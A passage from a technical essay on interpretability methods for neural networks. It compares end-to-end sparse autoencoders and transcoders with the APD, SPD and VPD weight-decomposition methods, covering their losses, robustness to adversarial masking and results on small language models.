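which never exceeds 1. With nλ = 1, losing a direction with σ² = 100 costs 25 times as much as losing one with σ² = 4 under squared error, but only about 1.5 times as much under the distortion term. The order of priority is still the same, unless the researcher gives some targets more weight than others. Squared error also has to remain in the loss. Rotating all the activations leaves every readout intact once the probes are retrained, but the network's later layers can't retrain, and the rotated activations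 would make no sense to them.

In three pairs of runs on GPT-2 small, the new SAEs had 10.6 to 11.4% less distortion than ordinary ones, with no higher squared error. Deshpande had aimed for roughly this reduction, choosing the lowest weight that gave at least 10% in a preliminary test. A higher weight reduced distortion by about 24% but raised squared error by 7%.

The new SAEs also had a 1 to 3% lower KL divergence on ordinary text when inserted into the unchanged network. But they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary SAEs on a task in which GPT-2 has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The differences are small, but they appeared in all three pairs. An end-to-end SAE is trained on the same kind of average KL divergence, so a low divergence doesn't rule out damage to a particular ability.

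### Whether end-to-end features are harder to interpret

Braun and colleagues claim in their abstract that end-to-end SAEs achieve their improvements without reducing interpretability. They tested this with automatic description scores for about 200 features per SAE, using only texts that strongly activated a feature. The table gives the average score of the SAE with the downstream term minus that of the local SAE, with 95% confidence intervals.

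| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The advantage in layers 2 and 6 disappears when the SAEs have the same L0, so it probably comes from using fewer features at a time. At equal L0, the SAEs trained with the downstream term show no sign of doing worse, although the intervals don't rule out a small disadvantage. A bigger limitation is that these comparisons cover only that version and not the pure end-to-end SAE, whose features were the least reproducible, so the claim in the abstract is broader than the test.

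Testing on strongly activating texts also makes features look easier to describe. Hu and colleagues had a language model use descriptions to judge whether new texts activated a feature. It was right 82 to 84% of the time when the activating texts were the strongest ones, but only 69 to 73% of the time when they were a random sample of all activating texts. Guessing would give 50%. (Automated scores have other weaknesses too, as the results on random networks showed.)

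Bushnaq and colleagues tested the features of transcoders trained purely end to end. They showed a language model several texts on which a feature fires and one intruder on which it doesn't, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their weight-based parts scored about as well as locally trained transcoders when they ignored cases where a part had very low importance. Transcoders trained end to end scored worse than those parts, which suggests that end-to-end training made features less coherent.

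Braun and Lee Sharkey co-wrote both papers, and the results don't strictly contradict each other. The 2024 paper covers SAEs trained with a downstream term at a single layer of GPT-2, while the other covers transcoders trained without that term to replace every MLP of a smaller model. The 2024 claim is reasonable for the SAEs that Braun and colleagues scored, but I would not extend it to pure end-to-end training. Part of the reason may be that transcoders compensate for each other. If a feature exists partly to cancel another transcoder's errors, the texts that activate it may have nothing recognisable in common.

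## Splitting the weights into parts instead of the activations

Transcoders can compensate for one another's errors because each one is a new function that imitates an MLP but is not constrained by the MLP's own weights. Parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and looks for the few parts that the network needs on each input. The interpretability company Goodfire explains its latest version of the method in *Paper Summary* (2026). The basic reason it gives for decomposing weights is that they carry out the computation, while activations are its inputs and outputs.

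### The case for starting from the weights

One practical argument for splitting the weights is that deleting a part of a weight matrix directly edits the network. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder, by contrast, computes its output by a different formula from the network's. Someone who understands a transcoder feature therefore still doesn't know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, and can't easily predict what the network will do on unfamiliar kinds of text.

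Another argument for splitting the weights is that it leaves less room for feature splitting. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, consider a layer that only applies one linear map. A transcoder can imitate this map with more and more features, each narrower than the last, and doing so lowers its sparsity penalty. Every new feature also adds connections to the features of neighbouring layers, so the description of a very simple layer keeps growing. Parts of the weights have less freedom to multiply in this way because they must add up to a fixed matrix, so any change to one part must be offset by the others.

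Braun and colleagues also use weights to define a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for exactly that pair. This suits the requirement that the network use its features. But the definition doesn't require that a person can put the property into words, so a decomposition could satisfy it completely and still consist of parts that nobody understands.

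Moving to the weights doesn't remove the identifiability problem. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which parts the network uses on real activations. Even a layer that copies two numbers unchanged can be a sum of simple parts in more than one way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

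If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the left-hand pair is better because each input needs only one of its parts, but both parts of the right-hand pair. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the right-hand pair is better. So a method has to use the data as well as the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes activations and weights jointly, while the methods below remove parts and measure how the output changes.

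### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues list four properties that the parts should have:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Each part contains as little machinery as possible.
- Removing the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output for that input unchanged.

A decomposition can easily meet some of these criteria and fail the others. If the whole network is treated as a single part, it adds up to the original weights and uses only one part per input, but that part isn't simple. Splitting the network into individual neurons is also exact, and each part is simple, but each input needs a great many of them.

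Papers use "faithfulness" for both the first and last properties. Both differ from reconstruction fidelity on the network's outputs. The parts can sum exactly to the original weights and still give a bad output once the supposedly unneeded ones are removed.

### APD: every part as large as the network

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each part P is a complete set of weights for the entire network, so one mechanism can stretch over several layers. For each input x, APD first runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. This estimate is the part's attribution. APD then adds up only the k parts with the highest attributions and runs the network again with this sum, κ(x), as its weights. Training minimises three losses:

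$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

Here θ* is the original weights, D is a distance between outputs, and s is 1 for the k chosen parts and 0 for the rest. The λ are the singular values of a part's matrix in layer l, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The penalty pushes down the matrix's rank, which is its number of nonzero singular values. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also made the second run match some of the original's hidden activations, because different computations can produce the same output.

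They tested APD on networks small enough that they thought they knew the mechanisms. The simplest is the toy network of Elhage and colleagues that squeezes five features into two dimensions:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of W holds the direction of one feature and matters only when that feature is present. W should therefore split into five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't find them because W has rank 2, so it returns at most two parts. APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their lengths were only about 0.89 of the true ones. This resembles the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in SAEs.

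In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, so it couldn't give each function its own neuron. Braun and colleagues allowed 130 parts, because some always become inactive during training, and found one part for each of the 100 functions. When they removed half of the parts at random, the output usually changed little if the parts for the current input remained, and a lot if they didn't. But some parts also carried a piece of a second function, so removing them worsened the output for inputs they weren't supposed to affect. When Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons over two layers, more parts mixed two functions.

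APD doesn't scale. Splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require 280 billion trainable numbers. APD is also very sensitive to k, the number of parts in use, which the researcher has to choose before knowing how many mechanisms an input involves.

Another weakness is that APD uses gradient attributions, which measure the effect of a tiny change, to estimate the effect of removing a whole part. Suppose one part of the hypothetical spam filter supplies all of a message's log-odds of 8, which correspond to a spam probability of 0.9997. The probability curve is nearly flat at that point, so the gradient estimate of the drop from removing the part is only about 0.003. Removing it would actually lower the probability to 0.5.

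### SPD: small parts and random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large parts, the fixed k and the gradient attributions. Their method, SPD, came out in June 2025 and splits each matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l \,(V_c^l)^\top$$

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation points along the direction V and outputs the direction U scaled by that amount. Storing one subcomponent of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which SPD needs to find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

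Each subcomponent gets a causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full). Measuring g directly would take far too many removals, so a small neural network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from how strongly the activation points along V. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

The mask can take any value between the importance g and 1. A g of 1 therefore keeps the subcomponent whole, a g of 0.95 lets training remove at most 5% of it, and a g of 0 lets training remove any amount. One loss compares the masked network's output with the original, and a similar loss masks one layer at a time. A penalty on g pushes every importance towards zero, so g stays high only where removing the subcomponent would damage the output. The last loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights,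 as in APD.

Penalising the squares of feature strengths would be a mistake in an SAE, because replacing one feature of strength 1 with two identical features of strength 1/2 would lower the penalty from 1 to 1/2. In SPD, splitting a needed subcomponent into halves raises the penalty from 1 to 2, because producing the output requires both halves in full. SPD can therefore safely use squares early in training, when they are easier to optimise.

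The table compares the two methods on Elhage and colleagues' network and on a version of it with an extra layer that copies its input. It gives the average cosine similarity between the parts and the true columns of W, followed by the ratio of their lengths.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
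| 5 in 2, with a copying layer | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with a copying layer | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

SPD has almost no shrinkage because it penalises the importance values and leaves the size of the weights alone.

The copying layer tests the argument about feature splitting. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for this layer and used two, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank 2. The choice of these two is arbitrary, as with the two ways of writing the copying matrix above, but it does no harm because nearly every input requires both, so they belong to one mechanism. SPD still has the rotation problem, but only in places where it doesn't matter, provided that someone groups the subcomponents correctly afterwards.

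SPD and APD gave different results on the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per function. APD had also found about one part per function in the matrix leading out, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all in use at once, in effect one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute the APD result to a badly chosen k. They also say they hadn't known the true mechanism of this matrix in advance. The phrase "known mechanisms" therefore overstates what was known about this test, and the APD paper had presented a probable error as a success.

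SPD has its own sensitive setting, the weight on the importance penalty. When this weight was too high, SPD also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one part per function. The team later traced most of this problem to a design flaw in the code that let importance values fall slightly below zero. The results for networks with two and three layers also varied with the random seed.

### Why removal has to work in any combination

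On each input, APD's minimality loss checks one case, with all the other parts removed, whereas SPD's masks check many. The difference matters when parts cancel, as when part A of the spam filter adds 3 to the log-odds of spam on an ordinary message and part B subtracts 3.

| Parts in place | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| A only | 1 | 0.73 |
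| B only | −5 | 0.007 |

Removing A and B together doesn't change the output, so a test that does this counts both as unimportant. But deleting A alone, perhaps because it seemed to matter only for invoices, would also change how the filter treats ordinary messages. Under the any-combination rule, both parts have an importance of 1 here, because masking just one of them changes the output.

Redundant parts pose the opposite problem. If A and B each supply enough evidence and a later layer ignores the surplus, the filter can lose either one but not both. The rule then accepts an importance of 1 for A and 0 for B, or the reverse, and the penalty on g is the same either way. Bushnaq and colleagues make the related point in the SPD paper that some networks compensate for a removed part, so a part can be causally important even though removing it would leave the output intact. In such cases, the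 importance values describe one sufficient set of parts, and another training run could produce a different set.

The best argument for the rule is a decomposition that passes every weaker test but is obviously wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate part for each training input, built to reproduce the network's output on that input and marked unimportant on all others. One more part, marked unimportant on every input, makes up the difference from the original weights. The parts then sum exactly to the original weights, and each training input needs only one part to reproduce the network's output perfectly. But this decomposition is a lookup table built only from the network's outputs, so it reveals nothing about how the network works, and it has no entry for a new input.

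The spam filter shows how the rule excludes a lookup table. The filter's last step multiplies the payment value by 4, so a payment request with the value 0.5 gets log-odds of 2. A lookup table for 1,000 messages could split this weight into 1,000 copies of 4, one per message, and a remainder of −3,996. Each message gets the right answer when only its own copy is in place. The other copies are supposedly unimportant for that message, so leaving one of them in should make no difference. But it doubles the weight to 8 and the log-odds to 4, which raises the spam probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

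More generally, if S₁ and S₂ are the sets of parts θ that two inputs need, the rule requires

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

and the same for x₂. A researcher can then combine the explanations of two inputs into one that covers both, and in principle continue until the explanation covers the whole network.

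### VPD: one training step

VPD, or adversarial parameter decomposition, is the version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a full language model in a paper dated April 2026. The model has 67 million parameters and is the same one whose MLPs they replaced with transcoders. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices of its attention layers and MLPs, starting with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents.

At first the subcomponents don't add up to the original weights, and they never do so perfectly. VPD keeps the difference as a remainder for each matrix:

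$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

With the remainder included, the sum is exact by definition. But a remainder can have any rank, so it could contain real computation. VPD therefore penalises its size and fixes its importance at zero on every input, so removing it must never matter. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what the network needs for chosen inputs, such as CSS code, and let a similar high-rank remainder handle everything else. This doesn't give a complete account of the network, but it takes much less computation. Their CSS decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the published decomposition of the same kind of four-layer model.

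Next, a causal importance network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. In SPD, each subcomponent's importance depended only on its own input. VPD uses a single transformer that takes the activations entering all 24 matrices and predicts all 38,912 importance values together. It can also use later tokens, which makes sense because a result computed at one token may matter only for a later prediction. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply about 540 million weights, so the importance network is roughly eight times as large as the model it helps to explain. The network isn't part of the explanation, and anyone can check its values by removing subcomponents, but a description length that counts only the subcomponents leaves out much of what is needed to find them.

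The importance values then set the range of the masks, as in SPD. At each token, VPD replaces the original matrix with

$$W'^{\,l}(r) = \sum_c m_c^l\, U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top + m_\Delta^l\,\Delta^l, \qquad m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

Each token gets its own masks, so the model effectively has different weights at each token.

VPD sets the values r in two ways. For random masks, it draws them uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies the masks to a random selection of the 24 matrices, leaving the others intact. The subcomponents therefore have to work alongside original layers as well as masked ones, much as Hu and colleagues' bridging loss requires of adapters. For adversarial masks, VPD adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. This can't alter a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but it can freely mask those that the importance network marks as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues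 added adversarial masks because decompositions trained only on random masks could do well on average and still fail badly on particular combinations of mask values.

Finally, VPD updates the subcomponents and the importance network together to lower the sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + 2\cdot10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

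The two reconstruction losses are the KL divergence between the original output and the masked output, averaged over a batch of B texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_W(x_b),\, f_{W'(r)}(x_b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_W(x_b),\, f_{W'(r)}(x_b)\big)$$

The other three keep importance values low, discourage frequently used subcomponents and shrink the remainder. With T tokens per text and N weights in total, they are

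$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

where s is a subcomponent's total importance over the batch:

$$s_c = \sum_{b,t} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$$

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to s at the start and about 0.40 at the end, so training increasingly pushes small, unneeded values toward zero.

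None of these losses trains the model to work with only the important subcomponents, although readers would want to use the result that way. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately left out such a loss. They found that including it made reconstruction almost perfect in that one setting, but this didn't show that the subcomponents captured any more of the real computation.

### What the frequency penalty rewards

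Even a rank-one matrix can take part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to take part in one computation when the activation pointed along V and in another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty does not favor separating the two. If each computation occurs on 100 tokens in a batch, never on the same token, and all importance values are 0 or 1, the penalty is the same whether one subcomponent handles both computations or two subcomponents handle one each.

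| | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent for both jobs | 200 | 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 |
| One subcomponent for each job | 100 + 100 = 200 | 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 |

The table leaves out the division by the number of tokens, which is the same in both rows. The frequency penalty favours separation by about one unit per token, because halving how often a subcomponent is used lowers the logarithm in its penalty by about 1.

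The justification comes from description length. A rounding error in a subcomponent does damage on every token that needs that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents must be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, doubling the number of tokens that need a subcomponent requires half a bit more for each of its stored numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by experiment and aren't confident it is the best one.

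As with MDL-SAEs, the outcome depends on how often the two jobs occur on the same tokens. Separate subcomponents would count twice on each shared token. With the published weights on the two penalties, one merged subcomponent has a lower total penalty once the jobs coincide on more than about 18 of their 100 tokens, assuming that a rank-one matrix can do both.

The penalty can't distinguish two unrelated jobs from one general job with two kinds of input. Let a subcomponent of the spam filter write "payment" in the direction U, whether the message is an invoice with the activation (1, 0) or an appeal for donations with the activation (0, 1). It is equal to the sum of two narrower subcomponents:

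$$U\,(1, 1) = U\,(1, 0) + U\,(0, 1)$$

Each kind of message needs only one of the two parts, and the other reads zero, so the pair satisfies the any-combination rule. If each kind appears on 100 tokens, the frequency penalty is lower for the pair by the same margin as before, and the general payment mechanism is lost. This is a form of feature splitting, but it is more limited than in SAEs because it works only where the weights can separate the inputs by direction. If both kinds of message had the same activation, they would need the same parts under every split.

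Mechanisms that are always in use cause a different problem. In a discussion of the paper, one of its writers conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token. VPD relies on sparse use to find the boundaries between mechanisms, and these circuits would not be used sparsely.

A complete mechanism may also need several subcomponents, often in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group them after training by another description-length cost. Each time a group is in use, it costs log₂ k bits to name it among k groups, plus α for each rank-one matrix inside it. Two equally common subcomponents should merge if

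$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where q is the probability that one is in use when the other is. With 10,000 groups and an α of 10, they merge when q is above about 0.6. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, because they found most single subcomponents understandable on their own. The grouping also considers only one token at a time, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens.

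### How hard the adversary should search

Taken literally, the any-combination rule is too strict. A network in superposition has many idle mechanisms that each add a little interference to the output, which normally roughly cancels. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents of the spam filter each shift a message's log-odds by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps every upward shift and removes every downward one changes it by 5, enough to raise a spam probability of 0.12 to 0.95. The rule would therefore count all 100 subcomponents as important, although the filter hardly uses any of them.

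Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find faults that affect many inputs, not accidents like this one. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must therefore use the same values r for every text in a batch. If the small shifts point in different directions for different messages, a mask tuned to one message typically moves another by only about 0.5, up or down. A shared mask can still expose a wrongly labelled part, such as A in the pair that cancels, because such a part does similar damage to every message of the same kind. A fresh search at each training step would be too slow, so VPD keeps one running set of values and improves it three times per step. The texts change with every batch, so the search can't easily fit any one of them.

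No one has yet found a principled way to decide how much of this robustness a decomposition needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring it to survive the removals that someone would plausibly make while studying or editing the model, on the inputs where they would make them. This is a sensible standard for someone planning a specific edit, but it is less useful for combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, because each added input brings more parts and more combinations that could fail. On their language model, a long enough search still found masks over supposedly unneeded subcomponents that ruined the output.

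## What weight decomposition has found and how much of the model it loses

The VPD decomposition of the four-layer language model uses an average of 205 rank-one subcomponents per token across 24 weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still live at the end of training, with an average causal importance above one in a million. Each token therefore uses about 2% of the live subcomponents, an average of eight or nine per matrix, while the matrices can have a rank of up to 768. The last layer uses 92 subcomponents per token and the second layer uses 19.

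### What 205 subcomponents preserve

These numbers matter only if so few subcomponents can reproduce the model's output. The table gives the cross-entropy loss and the pretraining compute recovered for several ways of masking the subcomponents, all of which exclude the remainder. The compute recovered is measured on the original model's training run.

| Subcomponents in place | CE loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
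|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure of 205 includes every subcomponent with an importance above 0, so the matching loss is 2.94. Random masks give a better result partly because they leave each unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average. Someone who reads only the important subcomponents is therefore studying a model that recovers about 12% of the compute, not 27%.

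A small gap in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute because most of the improvement comes early in training. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.8. Training lowered the loss to 2.94 with the first 12% of the compute, and the remaining 88% lowered it by only another 0.23. Losing that 0.23 reduces the probability of the correct next token by only about a fifth on geometric average, but it cancels all the improvement from the last 88% of the compute.

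These percentages depend on how the model was trained. It saw about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per weight, so its loss was improving very slowly by the end and even a tiny increase in loss undoes a lot of training. On the other hand, the learning rate was still high when the run had used 12% of its compute, so a separate run designed to stop there would probably have reached a lower loss. By that standard, the decomposition recovers even less.

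Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8 to 27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an SAE at a single layer. The 8 to 27% looks good because it covers every layer, but Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models trained about equally efficiently. I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison, because the models differ so much in size.

A masked model can match the original model's output while computing it differently, as the end-to-end SAEs showed. VPD has no loss that directly compares internal activations, but its squared error on them under random masks was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version that Bushnaq and colleagues trained to match them. So the other losses seem to produce most of the agreement that such a loss would bring.

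### What a longer search can break

How badly the decomposition does under adversarial masks depends on how many steps the search for them takes.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on a random selection of the matrices give a KL divergence of about 0.24. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the masked model is far worse than random guessing and must put almost all its probability on wrong tokens. All 128 texts in a batch shared the same masks, so a quirk of one text can't explain the damage.

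Complete robustness is too much to ask, so nobody knows which row of the table should count. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the search can mask two subcomponents of the same mechanism separately, while someone treating the mechanism as a unit would remove both together. They still say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much higher robustness is achievable.

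It therefore remains unproven that explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. Masks found with just twenty steps of search do more harm than random masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations in this way.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with VPD's important subcomponents, and compared the increase in CE loss at different levels of sparsity. L0 alone can't settle such a comparison, because a transcoder feature and a subcomponent are different kinds of object. They therefore counted sparsity in three ways:

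- The number of active features in each transcoder layer, or of active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- The number of active parts that contribute to one MLP's output. For VPD this includes both of the MLP's matrices, and for a cross-layer transcoder it includes features from earlier layers.
- The total number of weights in all the active parts.

These counts can rank the two methods differently. In this model, a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while a per-layer transcoder feature has 768 + 768 = 1,536. Suppose VPD used 20 subcomponents per matrix and a transcoder used 64 features per layer. VPD would be sparser on the first count (20 against 64) and the second (40 against 64), but it would use about 154,000 weights per MLP, compared with 98,000 for the transcoder.

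In the actual test, VPD had a smaller loss increase at a given sparsity on all three counts. But the transcoders had been trained on squared error at each layer, as is standard, while VPD trains on the model's output, which the test measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the output too, this advantage disappeared, though VPD kept its stability on inputs that differed from those in training. The first comparison may therefore show the benefit of training on the output more than any benefit of decomposing weights.

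### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

VPD did better on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In all four runs, including the original, 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents stayed live, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (The earlier figure of 9,972 used a different definition of "live.") With transcoders, the number of live features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

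They then checked whether the larger transcoders had split existing features or found new ones. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of features had more than one match in the transcoder with 32,000, which is a sign of splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

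The 2.7% is weaker evidence than the steady count, because VPD subcomponents often have no close match in another run. Across random seeds, a subcomponent's best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the direction it writes, 0.52 for the direction it reads, and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. All three averages are well below the figure for locally trained per-layer transcoders. If the best match is typically around 0.5, few subcomponents can have two matches above 0.5, whether or not VPD splits mechanisms.

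Even with a steady count, the researcher influences how finely VPD divides the model through the choice of penalties. In their advice on training, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that too little weight on the frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. VPD still improves on SAEs and transcoders by removing the dependence on dictionary size.

### An attention pattern spread over several heads

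In a post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues present the decomposition of attention layers as an important advance, since SAEs and transcoders have not worked well on them. An attention layer computes a query for the current token and a key for each token up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more information the layer moves from that token to the current one. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and each head compares its own slice of the queries and keys. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but a VPD subcomponent can span all six.

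Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents also splits the match between two tokens. For a current token with activation x_t and an earlier one with activation x_s, the score in head h is

$$Z^h_{t,s} = \sum_{c,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_{t-s}\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'}^\top x_s\big)$$

Each term pairs one query subcomponent c with one key subcomponent c'. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate these subcomponents. The middle factor measures how well the subcomponents match in that head, and the matrix R makes the match depend on the distance between the tokens.

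Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, produce previous-token attention in several heads of the second layer at once. The usual approach would call one head in that layer the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The two subcomponents match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

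Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the activation that each head reads and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less, so the heads don't seem to be copying the same information. They think spreading the behaviour over several heads may let the layer move more information than one head could, though they call this evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text when paired with a different key subcomponent, which is important on about 16% of tokens and responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. A label for the query subcomponent alone would therefore be incomplete, because its effect depends on the key subcomponent it is paired with. This makes it less likely that someone can understand each part separately and then add up the explanations.

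### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the mechanism, changing one should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after a colon or another opening character. They couldn't link every colon to "o", because colons have many other uses. But the third layer has several subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely anywhere else.

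They chose one of these and kept the direction V that it reads, but replaced the direction U that it writes:

$$U V^\top \;\longrightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\,V^\top$$

Here u_o is the direction that raises the probability of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent takes a negative value on emoticons. The edit worked. Raising α made "o" more likely but also changed more of the model's other predictions.

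Bushnaq and colleagues compared these side effects with those of low-rank adapters, small additions to the same weight matrix trained to predict "o" after emoticon openings and otherwise leave the model's behavior unchanged. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed the model's predictions less than the hand edit did near emoticons, but more on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed them less in both cases.

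The success rate also covers only tokens on which the edited subcomponent is active, so emoticons that the subcomponent misses don't count as failures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" and suggest that hand edits may be useful where labelled examples are scarce. But the decomposition also supplied the adapters' training examples, which were texts on which the subcomponent was important. Finding good training data may have been more useful in this case than the edit itself.

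### Earlier tests on small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had already applied SPD, VPD's predecessor, to transformers. They first trained a two-layer model, with one attention head per layer and no MLPs, on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first appearance. To do this, it first records, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. At the final position, it then finds that earlier position and copies the identity of the token there.

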